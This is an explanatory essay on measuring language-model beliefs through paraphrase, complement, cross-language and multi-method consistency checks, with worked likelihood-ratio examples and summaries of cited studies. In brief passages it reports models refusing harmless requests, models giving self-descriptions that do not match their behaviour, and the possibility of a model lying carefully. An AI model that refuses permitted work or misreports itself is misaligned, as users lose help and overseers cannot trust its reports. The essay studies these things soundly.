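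A bias can still look like a belief if its direction changes between a question and its negation. A model that answers "No" to any question containing "not" and "Yes" to every other question would accept all eight wordings about the Weisshorn and reject all eight of their negations, so the formulas would score it as having a perfect belief and no bias. To catch this, a researcher could write some complements without "not", as in "Is the Matterhorn at least as high as the Weisshorn?", and add "not" to some wordings of the original. The results would then show that the model's answers depend on the word "not" rather than on the proposition.

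The model that always gives the most common answer for a relation was perfectly consistent on ParaRel, but it is easy to catch because its answer stays the same when a different subject is put into the sentence. A model that relies on cues in the subject's name is harder to catch because its answer does change with the subject, often toward the correct one.

The fame of a mountain is a similar cue. A model that treats the more famous mountain as the higher one will answer a question and its complement coherently, and often correctly. If the more famous mountain is higher in 80% of the pairs a researcher chooses, the model will score 80% without using any information about heights. If the researcher instead chooses pairs so that the more famous mountain is lower half the time, the score falls to 50%, and all the errors occur on the pairs where fame is misleading.

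This design balances fame against height rather than "Yes" against "No". A researcher has to suspect a cue before balancing it, and no set can balance every possible cue. The design also tests how the model handles mountains in general, so it can't show what produced one particular answer. Checking which answer a cue favors can help with that. The Matterhorn is far more famous than the Weisshorn, so a model that relied on fame would say the Weisshorn is lower. A "Yes" to the original question therefore can't come from fame, although it could still come from a preference for "Yes" or for the mountain named first.

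## Changes of wording that should leave the answer alone, and changes that should alter it

Balancing a question set controls only for cues that a researcher already suspects. Psychologists use a more general requirement, called measurement invariance, to check that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups, such as speakers of different languages. For a language model, conditions such as wordings, answer formats or languages take the place of groups.

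### Measurement invariance and its grades

Let θ be the quantity that the answers are supposed to measure, X the answer, and g the condition. The standard definition, which the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993, requires that

F(X given θ and g) = F(X given θ)

where F is the distribution of answers. If θ is the strength of a model's belief and g is the wording, this means that once the strength of the belief is fixed, the wording makes no further difference to the answer.

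Nobody can observe θ directly, so psychologists test the requirement by fitting an equation to the answers in each condition. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the simplest version, in which the answer to item i is

X = α + λ × θ + noise

The loading λ is how much the answer moves when θ rises by one unit, and the intercept α is the average answer when θ is zero. Each item has its own α and λ. Invariance comes in grades, depending on how much of the equation is the same in every condition:

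| Grade | What is the same in every condition | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which quantity | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The above, and the loadings | How θ relates to other things |
| Scalar | All of the above, and the intercepts | Average levels of θ |

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same questions in English and German. Under metric invariance, a given increase in belief raises acceptance equally in both languages. But if the German intercepts are higher, the model will accept more propositions in German even though it believes them no more strongly. Scalar invariance rules this out by also requiring equal intercepts.

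Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance in a single item, where the chance of a given answer differs between conditions even though θ is the same. In item response theory, log-odds of "Yes" = a × (θ − b). Suppose a is 1, and b is 0 for "Is the Weisshorn higher than the Matterhorn?" and −1 for "The Weisshorn is higher than the Matterhorn, isn't it?"

| Strength of belief (θ) | "Yes" to the plain question | "Yes" to "isn't it?" |
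|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 27% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% |

The second wording is easier to affirm at every value of θ. At temperature 0, a model with θ at −0.5 would answer "No" to the plain question and "Yes" to the second wording, so a paraphrase test would record an inconsistency. With θ at −2 or 2, the two answers would match, although the wording shifts the log-odds by the same amount. A consistency score can therefore be high because most of the propositions were far from the threshold, rather than because the wordings have the same effect.

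Wordings can also differ in a. If a third wording had a b of 0 but an a of only 0.5, the model would answer "Yes" 73% of the time at θ = 2 and 27% at θ = −2. It would answer "Yes" to that wording less often than to the plain question when it believes the proposition, and more often when it doesn't.

When two groups of people answer an item differently, the item may be at fault or the groups may really differ, so psychologists need other items they trust to compare the groups. Researchers can more easily rule out a real difference when they put the same proposition to the same model, because its weights, and so whatever it learned about the mountains in training, don't change between wordings. But some wordings add information. "Isn't it?" suggests that the user thinks the Weisshorn is higher, and a model could reasonably treat that as slight evidence.

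### Early tests and the dispute over strictness

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) put 50 personality items to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They compared the answers with those of about a million people to test invariance between people and language models. They scored the reversed items backwards, then subtracted the average of those scores from the average on the forward items to calculate what they called agree bias. On a five-point scale, it was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for each of the other two models. These figures are twice what Meyer and colleagues' formula would give. GPT-4's figure was not statistically significant, since about one person in nine had a higher one.

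The researchers then had each model complete a 60-item questionnaire 100 times while playing different people, described in short lines such as "I love to hike." Human answers to this questionnaire fall into five clear groups of items, one for each personality trait. No model reproduced the five groups under any of the prompts, so even configural invariance failed. In one setting, Llama 2's answers fell into two groups. The descriptions may be part of the reason, because a love of hiking reveals little about how anxious or tidy someone is. But without something like them, the models' answers varied too little to analyse.

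Sühr and colleagues (2026) add that average scores can make a model look human even when its answers don't reflect the traits being tested. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly 3 on any trait with half its items reverse-scored.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute among researchers who compare values across countries. Christian Welzel and others argue that requiring strict invariance is excessive, while Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations distort the conclusions. Welzel's index of "emancipative" values, which include personal autonomy and equality, fails the invariance test across countries, except for its questions on pro-choice attitudes.

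Didenko and colleagues' experiment shows why the answer depends on the purpose. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios with two defensible options each, and counted how often each model chose the secular or emancipative option. On average, models chose it 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. The models' ranking changed less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, although some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. Translating the scenarios into Russian moved the scores of 11 models by only 3 or 4 points on average, and the rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 for emancipative values and 0.79 for secular ones.

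A researcher can therefore rank models without scalar invariance, but needs it to claim that a particular model accepts a particular proposition. Even the stable ranking could partly reflect a response bias. The option that counted towards the score came second in 91.5% of the scenarios the researchers could classify, and they never reversed the order in the main experiment. A model that favours second options would rank high in every role and both languages. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers have no record of the pilot's size.

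### Why a constant answer passes

A model that answers "Yes" to everything satisfies the definition of invariance. Its answers have the same distribution in every condition, and in the equation above λ is zero in all of them, so the loadings are equal. It also passes every paraphrase test. A useful set of questions must therefore include changes that ought to alter the answer, and the researcher must know in advance how:

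| Change to "Is the Weisshorn higher than the Matterhorn?" | Example | Correct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Does the Weisshorn exceed the Matterhorn in altitude?" | None |
| Complement | "Is the Matterhorn at least as high as the Weisshorn?" | The answer reverses, and the two probabilities add up to 1 |
| Near-identical sentence | "Is the Weissmies higher than the Matterhorn?" | The answer changes to "No" |
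| Stronger claim | "Is the Weisshorn at least 20 metres higher than the Matterhorn?" | The probability stays the same or falls |
| Added evidence | A credible new survey puts the Matterhorn at 4,600 metres | The probability falls |

The Weissmies is another Swiss mountain, about 500 metres lower than the Weisshorn. The question about it differs from the original by only a few letters but has the opposite answer. The version about a climber on top of the Weisshorn has the same answer as the original, though it shares far fewer words with it. A model that reacts to how similar two sentences look would keep its answer for the Weissmies and change it for the climber, which is wrong in both cases.

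Scoring such questions in pairs makes the test stricter. If a model earns credit only when it answers both the Weisshorn and the Weissmies questions correctly, one that always answers "Yes" scores zero, and one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the pairs. Both would get half the questions right if each question were scored separately. A model that treats the more famous mountain as the higher one also fails this pair, because it answers "No" both times.

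In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) tested both kinds of change together. Two small OpenAI models read evidence about which of three states was true, in scenarios with known correct probabilities. Dixon used a fitted formula to convert the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers into probabilities for the three states. Across 24 scenarios, paraphrases kept the result within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states lowered those figures to 70.8% and 81.3%, although the prompt contained the same information.

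The models did respond to the evidence. When Dixon replaced part of it with contradictory evidence, the estimate moved in the correct direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs. This change shifted the models' answer probabilities three to four times as far as adding an irrelevant administrative sentence did, though the ratio is rough because the comparisons used only 12 scenarios per model. The effect of order matters more for paraphrase studies. The eight wordings about the Weisshorn contain no evidence to reorder, so a set like that cannot reveal this effect.

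### Rules of probability as checks

Replacing a question with its complement should change the answer in a known way, even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a general method on this idea for outputs that people can't easily check, such as judgements of chess positions and forecasts. The researcher chooses several inputs that are related in a known way, then checks whether the outputs are related as the inputs imply. Paraphrase consistency is the simplest case, in which similar inputs should produce similar outputs.

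For forecasts, the relations come from probability theory. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, check three of them:

- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- If one event includes another, it should be at least as probable. A film is at least as likely to score 90% or more with critics as 95% or more.
- An event and its complement should have probabilities that add up to 1.

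A forecaster who breaks such a rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two teams will win, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 60% and 50%. If the forecaster treats these as fair prices, they would pay 60 cents and 50 cents for two tickets, each worth a dollar if its team wins. The tickets cost $1.10 together and pay out $1, so the forecaster loses 10 cents whichever team wins.

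Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions both in separate chats and in a single chat. The single chat is the easier test, because the model can see its earlier numbers and make the next one fit. If it has just given an event 70%, it can subtract to get 30% for the complement. When they supplied evidence and asked for updated probabilities, models that answered without reasoning generally broke the rules of probability, while recent models that could reason and run code did far better. But a number that a model calculates on request may not reflect a belief it already held.

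Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much money a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model. They asked 15 models how likely a share's return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 40.00% to one range, 38.33% to the range next to it, and 81.67% to the two together, although the separate figures add up to 78.33%. Betting a third of a dollar on each of the two ranges and a third of a dollar against the combined range would have earned about 1.1 cents whatever the share did.

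The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with the average squared error of the forecasts between 0.197 and 0.216 for every model. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Their measure also depends on which questions the researcher asks, since adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. Irrelevant details in the prompt sometimes raised the profit tenfold.

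Passing one kind of check says little about passing another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that GPT-4o mini's forecasts of news events failed 27% of paraphrase checks and 43% of negation checks. They then asked the model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the contradictions, in up to four rounds:

| Adjustment, after four rounds | Paraphrase checks failed | Negation checks failed |
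|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 43% |
| Using paraphrases | 3% | 44% |
| Using negations | 17% | 9% |
| Using both | 2% | 6% |

Adjusting the model's forecasts for paraphrases made them almost fully consistent across rewordings. Its forecasts for statements and their negations still contradicted each other as often as before, though the contradictions were about a third smaller on average. A developer who tested only paraphrases would have missed these contradictions.

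### Complements compared with paraphrases

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, compared the two kinds of change under the same conditions. They were studying simulations in which language models play people who influence one another's opinions. In each round, a model sees a claim, its own current probability for that claim and the probabilities of its neighbours, and reports a new probability. To form the complement, the researchers changed all of these together. In one pair, the claim was that a hidden token was red or that it was blue, and the token had to be one or the other:

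| | Original | Complement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The token is red | The token is blue |
| Model's current probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Neighbours' probabilities | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 |

The two columns contain the same information, so the model's two reports should add up to 1. On 2,304 situations from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's reports added up to 1.18 on average. Under the bias formula for yes/no questions, this is a 9-point lean towards calling the displayed claim true. The lean changed when the prompt also included the official source that settled the claim, with the average sum dropping to 0.89.

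Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. On 48 fact-checked claims, Qwen's paired reports added up to an average of 1.35 for true claims and 1.02 for false ones. The pairs for false claims missed 1 by an average of 0.29, but some were above 1 and others below, so their average sum came out close to 1.

For a controlled comparison, Imel and Qi wrote 24 situations like the one with the token, each with exactly two outcomes, and paraphrased every claim. They tested Qwen, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In all three models, with or without evidence, the gap between complements was two to ten times as large as the change that a paraphrase produced. Trouble with the word "not" can't explain this, because the main test used positive descriptions such as "blue" in place of "not red". Random sampling can't either, since the gap remained when the researchers averaged 80 answers to each question.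 When the prompt stated which outcome had occurred, though, Qwen and Llama each gave exactly complementary answers to nearly three quarters of the pairs.

Averaging a report with 1 minus the report for the opposite statement guarantees that the two agree, and it is the same calculation as the trait formula with a midpoint of 0.5. The result can still be wrong. After five rounds of simulation with evidence, averaging left Qwen with a larger error than the better of the two original wordings did. A model that always reports 0.5 is perfectly consistent without any averaging, but its reports are never informative.

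The three models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters and ran in compressed versions. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that a model that reasons before answering might do much better. The prompt also supplied the starting probability and told the model to play a participant, so the experiment shows how models handle stated probabilities, not what they believe about the world. The comparison with paraphrases is still useful, because anyone who tested these models only with paraphrases would have concluded that their reports depended little on how the claim was put.

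### Asking in other languages

Translation changes more of a question's wording than most paraphrases do. In Italian the Matterhorn is called the Cervino, so a model that answers the Weisshorn question correctly in both English and Italian isn't relying on the sound of the name "Matterhorn". It could still be relying on the mountain's fame, which translation doesn't change.

In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola gave 11 open models factual questions in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, with three rewordings in each language. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, on a scale where 100 means identical. Every model's answers were 3 to 9 points less similar with all six languages pooled than within English. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, had the largest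 gap, scoring 55 in English and 46 overall.

These scores measure how similar the answers' vectors are, not the percentage of answers that match. Two different cities can have similar vectors, and the same name in two scripts can have slightly different ones. Accuracy is a clearer sign that answers changed with the language. On translations of the same questions, Qwen3 235B was right 47% of the time in English and 33% in Japanese, so it must have been right in English and wrong in Japanese on at least 14% of them. Yet its answers within Japanese were nearly as similar to one another as its answers within English, with scores of 52 and 55.

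Faulty translations could explain some of this. Other models wrote them, and the researchers checked samples only in English and Italian, where about 95% kept the meaning. Or the model may store a fact in a form that is easier to retrieve with English questions. Either way, agreement among Japanese rewordings would be poor evidence of how the model answers in English. There is also less reason to say that a model believes a proposition if it accepts it only in English.

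### Asking by other methods

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a broader check in 1959, the multitrait–multimethod table. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates the results. Measures of the same trait should correlate strongly even if the methods differ, and measures of different traits should correlate much less even if the method is the same. Sühr and colleagues (2023) call these two requirements convergent and divergent validity.

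Suppose a researcher asks a model about many pairs of mountains, and wants to know both which it believes is higher and which it believes climbers reached the top of first. One method is a yes/no question. The other is a practical task, such as choosing a mountain for a climber who wants the higher summit, or putting the two first ascents in order for a history book. These invented correlations show what the researcher might find:

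| Answers compared | If beliefs drive the answers | If the yes/no format drives its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Height by yes/no, height by task | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Height by yes/no, first ascent by yes/no | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Height by yes/no, first ascent by task | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column could describe a model that answers "Yes" whenever the first name in the question sounds familiar. Its yes/no answers about height would agree across any number of rewordings. But they would also resemble its answers about first ascents, which have nothing to do with height, and would not predict what it does in the task.

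Contreras (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies had found that models' answers to human personality questionnaires don't predict their behaviour, but this might be because human traits describe models poorly. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers to 100 of the items grouped into five traits. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each trait, and the same five traits appeared in both halves of the data.

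The models then answered 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits, and three AI judges rated all of them. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
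| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports barely matched either group's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The self-reports also varied with the format of the questions. Models that scored high on a tendency when rating statements about it were no more likely to score high when choosing between responses to a scenario (average correlation −0.07).

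The sample of 25 models was small, and error in the human ratings capped the possible correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78. Correcting for that error left the correlations for four of the five traits near zero. The correlation for verbosity was 0.71 after correction, but the uncorrected value was too imprecise to rule out zero. Self-reports agreed with AI judges on responsiveness, so a researcher who had used only AI judges to validate that scale would have thought it worked well.

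Models' statements about the world may match their behavior even when their statements about themselves don't. Training can reward a model for describing itself as careful or helpful without making it so, but the model can learn the height of a mountain from many texts. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the best models' probability estimates predicted their decisions.

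## How strongly agreement supports a belief

Eight matching answers can come from a belief or from something else, so their value as evidence depends on how likely they would be in each case. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(answers given belief) / P(answers given no belief)

Multiplying the odds of belief before the test by the ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 means the answers are no evidence either way.

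### The eight answers as evidence

Suppose a model that believes the Weisshorn is higher says "Yes" to each of eight wordings with probability 0.95, because it occasionally makes mistakes, and a model with no belief guesses "Yes" with probability 0.5. If the answers are independent, the believer says "Yes" all eight times with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.66, and the guesser with probability 0.5⁸, or 0.0039, so eight yeses are about 170 times as likely from the believer. Someone who initially thought belief and guessing equally likely should now be over 99% sure of belief, and someone who gave belief only a 10% chance should now give it 95%.

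Suppose instead that a model without the belief has a 30% chance of following a cue that makes it say "Yes" every time, and otherwise guesses. The probability that such a model gives eight yeses rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0039, or 0.303, and the likelihood ratio falls to 2.2. A prior probability of 50% then rises only to 69%, and one of 10% rises to 20%.

Asking more questions with the same cue barely helps. The top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below 0.3, so the ratio can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3. In this example it doesn't even get that far:

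| Wordings, all answered "Yes" | Ratio if non-believers only guess | Ratio if 30% of them follow the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 170 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 380,000 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 4.9 million | 0.97 |

The last column falls after five wordings because a model that follows a cue always answers "Yes", while one that holds the belief occasionally doesn't. By the twenty-fourth "Yes", an unbroken run is slightly more likely from a model that follows the cue than from one that holds the belief.

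Complements work much better. A cue that forces "Yes" also forces it for "Is the Matterhorn at least as high as the Weisshorn?", where a believer should say "No". If the model answers two such questions correctly after its eight yeses, only belief and lucky guessing remain:

0.95¹⁰ / (0.7 × 0.5¹⁰) = 0.599 / 0.00068 ≈ 880

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first complement, which raises the ratio from 2.2 to about 460. The second multiplies the ratio by 1.9, as any other question would, because only guessing is left to rule out.

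These figures assume that believers err independently and at the same rate on every question, that guesses are independent, and that the cue always affects the complement in the same way as the original. The 30% is also a guess. The assumption about the cue is easy to doubt. Suppose one cue-follower in ten follows a cue that favours the Weisshorn itself, such as a vague association between its name and height. That model would answer "No" to the complement, just as a believer would. The probability of all ten answers without belief is then 0.03 + 0.00068, and the ratio drops from 880 to about 20. Asking more complements could never raise it above 33. The possibility that the model is lying carefully, or following a script that covers both forms of the question, would weaken the evidence in the same way.

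Assuming that guesses are independent also tends to overstate the evidence for a belief. At temperature 0, a model that is guessing may repeat its first answer every time. It then has a 50% chance of answering yes all eight times, and the likelihood ratio, with the cue included, is 1.02.

### How many independent answers a set is worth

Most sets fall somewhere between eight separate answers and one repeated answer. If each answer has variance v, and any two have a correlation of r, the average of n answers has a variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of m independent answers has a variance of v / m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent answers:

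effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten answers with a correlation of r = 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent answers (10 / 6.4). Collecting more answers can't raise that number above about 1.7 (1/r).

| Correlation (r) | Ten answers are worth | Unlimited answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

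Here r is the correlation that remains once the belief is fixed, so unlike the correlation in the Spearman–Brown formula, it measures only shared error. Nobody can observe r directly, but a researcher could estimate it by asking the model about invented mountains, as Saynova and colleagues asked about invented people.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, and it converts only roughly into a likelihood ratio. In the example with the cue, non-believers' answers have a correlation of 0.23, so eight answers count as about three independent ones. Three independent answers would give a ratio of about 3.1, but the true ratio is 2.2. The formula uses only the average correlation, while the ratio also depends on how often a non-believer's answers all agree.

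### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem in witness testimony. Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the modern debate to a 1946 book by C. I. Lewis. Lewis imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Even if each report adds little and the story is improbable to begin with, the reports together can make it highly probable. A false witness has many stories to choose from, so several false witnesses are unlikely to choose the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a large collection.

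Matching answers to yes/no questions are weaker evidence of a stored belief than matching answers to open questions, because a model that guesses has only two answers to choose from. Suppose a researcher instead asks for the Weisshorn's height in metres, in two wordings. A model that guesses evenly among the thousand whole numbers from 4,000 to 4,999 will match itself one time in a thousand. A model that has stored a figure and gives it 95% of the time will match itself 90% of the time. Two matching answers are therefore about 900 times as likely from a model with a stored figure as from one that guesses, which is stronger evidence than ten yes/no questions provided. But the match doesn't show that the figure is correct, and it is much weaker evidence if the model tends to give the same number whenever it guesses the height of a Swiss mountain.

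Lewis thought that agreement could strengthen reports only if each had some credibility on its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, truth-telling becomes the only available explanation, even if no single report has any weight. In 2002 Olsson proved that Lewis was right, provided the reports are independent of each other given whether the story is true or false. A worthless report is equally likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so the combined ratio of any number of worthless reports is also 1, and their agreement gives the story no support.

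The same applies to leading questions. If models with and without the belief are equally likely to say "Yes" to "The Weisshorn is higher, isn't it?", a "Yes" is no evidence of the belief, even if the model repeats it across a hundred such wordings.

Defenders of BonJour have replied by redefining what counts as a worthless report. Michael Huemer gave an early version of the argument against BonJour in 1997, but later rejected it. On Huemer's newer definition, a report has no weight of its own if it and a contradictory report from a second witness together leave the probability unchanged. Witnesses who are right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, meet this definition, because a "Yes" and a "No" from them cancel out. Two yeses have a ratio of 5.4, so agreement does help, but a single "Yes" already has a ratio of 2.3, so it wasn't worthless in the ordinary sense. William Roche suggests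 that BonJour meant only reports that leave the story's probability at 50%. Such reports can also have considerable weight, since raising a probability from 10% to 50% takes a ratio of 9. Neither reply shows that agreement is evidence of belief when models would answer a paraphrase the same way whether or not they held the belief.

### Ruling out a live rival

Scientists call a result robust if they get it by several different methods. The philosopher of science William Wimsatt explained the appeal of robustness with a calculation. If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead is pⁿ. With p at 0.3 and eight methods, that is about one in 15,000. This figure would be far too low for eight rewordings that share a cue, because the cue misleads on all eight or none, so the probability that all eight mislead stays at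 30%.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong requirement even for good experiments. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that the pollen's unusual shape was responsible. Pollen from other plants moved too. So did powdered minerals, which ruled out a force peculiar to living things. The experiments were far from independent because they shared most of their equipment and conditions. They were valuable because each could have ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Physicists eventually concluded that moving molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles around.

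On Schupbach's account, a new test strengthens the case for a hypothesis under these conditions:

- Earlier tests have given a result that the hypothesis explains, but a rival explains it too.
- The two compete, so that accepting one removes the need for the other.
- The hypothesis strongly predicts that the new test will give the same result, and the rival strongly predicts that it won't.
- The new test does give the same result.

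Schupbach also works out how large the gain is. When the two explanations exclude each other, it depends on how plausible the rival was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier results. The example with the cue meets the conditions if "No" to the complement counts as the same result as "Yes" to the original. Starting from even odds of belief, the probabilities are:

| Explanation | Before any questions | After eight yeses | After a correct "No" to one complement |
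|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 50% | 68.7% | 99.8% |
| Cue | 15% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Guessing | 35% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

After eight "Yes" answers, the cue is the only serious alternative explanation to belief, and asking the complement rules it out. A ninth "Yes" to another paraphrase would not rule out the cue, and would slightly lower the probability of belief, to 67.7%. A new question adds little unless it tests for the cue, however different it looks.

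A model can also hold a belief and be swayed by a cue. It might believe that the Weisshorn is higher and still lean so strongly towards "Yes" that it fails the complement. Schupbach allows for rival explanations that could both be true, and shows that ruling one out normally still supports the other. Passing the complement is therefore better evidence for belief than failing it is against belief.

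Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it extends to scientific models. If several models of an epidemic predict that a policy will work, the policy's real-world success can't explain their agreement unless we add that the models are good enough to detect whether it would succeed. Harris argues that we can't add this when the models make incompatible assumptions about the world.

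Rewordings put to a single language model don't have that problem, but Harris's comparison with ordinary measurement still applies to them. A person's weight explains the number on the scales only if the scales work, and a belief explains a "Yes" only if the model understands the question and reports what it believes. Agreement therefore supports the joint claim that the model holds the belief, understands the question and reports what it believes. To infer that the Weisshorn really is higher, a researcher would also need evidence that the model's beliefs about mountains are usually true.

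### When varied evidence supports a hypothesis less

In 2002 and 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that varied evidence can support a hypothesis less than repetition does, although it usually seems better. In their model, an unreliable source gives random answers, like the guesser. Claveau (2013) objected to this assumption and treated unreliable sources as systematically biased, like the cue-follower. With that change, two fully independent sources always support a hypothesis more than a single source used twice, but for partly independent sources, greater independence can still reduce support. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, also conclude that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability.

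Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found a more troubling exception, which can arise even when sources are probably reliable. Their numbers can be applied to a test of unprompted behaviour. Suppose a researcher has a model write an essay and a quiz about the Alps, then asks a second model, the grader, whether each text treats the Weisshorn as higher than the Matterhorn. A model that believes the Weisshorn is higher treats it that way in a third of its texts, while a model without that belief does so in only 1%. The grader has a 75% chance of being reliable, an 8% chance of finding the claim in every text, and a 17% chance of never finding it. The researcher starts out 50% confident that the model holds the belief.

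If the grader finds the claim in the essay, belief rises to 79%. If it then finds the claim in the quiz as well, belief falls to 67%. Even a believer would make the claim in both texts only about one time in nine, so two positive verdicts are a sign that the grader finds the claim everywhere. The probability that it does so rises from 8% to 39% after the first verdict and 67% after the second. Grading the essay again would have changed nothing, because this grader is consistent. Claveau and Grenier's formulas also show what would happen if a second, independent grader checked the second text:

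| Second positive verdict | From the same grader | From an independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| On the essay again | 79% | 94% |
| On the quiz | 67% | 93% |

The result fits Schupbach's account. A grader that finds the claim in every text would also find it in a second text, so adding a text can't rule out this kind of grader, but adding a second grader can. In this example, changing the grader matters far more than changing the text.

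Across the parameter values that Claveau and Grenier examined, testing a second consequence of a hypothesis was worse than retesting the first in only 28% of cases with a shared source and 18% with independent sources. They conclude that preferring varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb. The exception also happens only if a true hypothesis often fails to produce the evidence. That usually isn't the case for direct questions, since a model that holds the belief should nearly always answer them correctly, but such a model may easily write about the Alps without comparing the two mountains.

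### Agreement on a wrong answer

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) argue in *From Form(s) to Meaning* that a model's agreement with itself is better evidence of a single underlying representation when the answer is wrong than when it is right. A model could learn a correct fact separately from English and German texts, and its answers in the two languages would then match without coming from a shared representation. It is much less likely to have learned the same mistake separately from both.

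A likelihood ratio can test this argument. Suppose a model gives answer x to a question with probability P(x) in each language. If one representation determines both answers, both are x with probability P(x). If each language has its own and they are independent, the probability is P(x)². The ratio is therefore

P(x) / P(x)² = 1 / P(x)

If the model is right 80% of the time, agreement on the right answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. If its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each has a probability of 2%, so agreement on one of them has a ratio of 50 and is strong evidence of a stable belief. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, with a probability of 20%, so the ratio falls to 5.

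But the formula doesn't depend on whether x is true. Wrong answers are better evidence only when they are rarer, and a shared bias can make a particular wrong answer common. To illustrate consistent error, Ohmer and colleagues use the example of a model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. The capital is Rabat, but Marrakesh is famous in both languages, so a model could make this mistake twice by naming a well-known Moroccan city, without ever having read that Marrakesh is the capital. If the model had a 60% chance of answering Marrakesh and a 30% chance of answering Rabat in each language, agreement on Rabat would be better evidence than agreement on Marrakesh, with a ratio of 3.3 compared with 1.7.

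The researchers' own results in *Separating form and meaning* (2023) leave both explanations open. They had GPT-3.5 translate English test questions into German, so that the two versions should mean the same by the model's own standards, then compared its answers. The questions came from PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences have the same meaning, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

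| | PAWS-X | XNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Right English answers repeated in German | 89% | 77% |
| Wrong English answers repeated in German | 67% | 66% |
| Wrong English answers repeated in a second English run | 98% | 96% |

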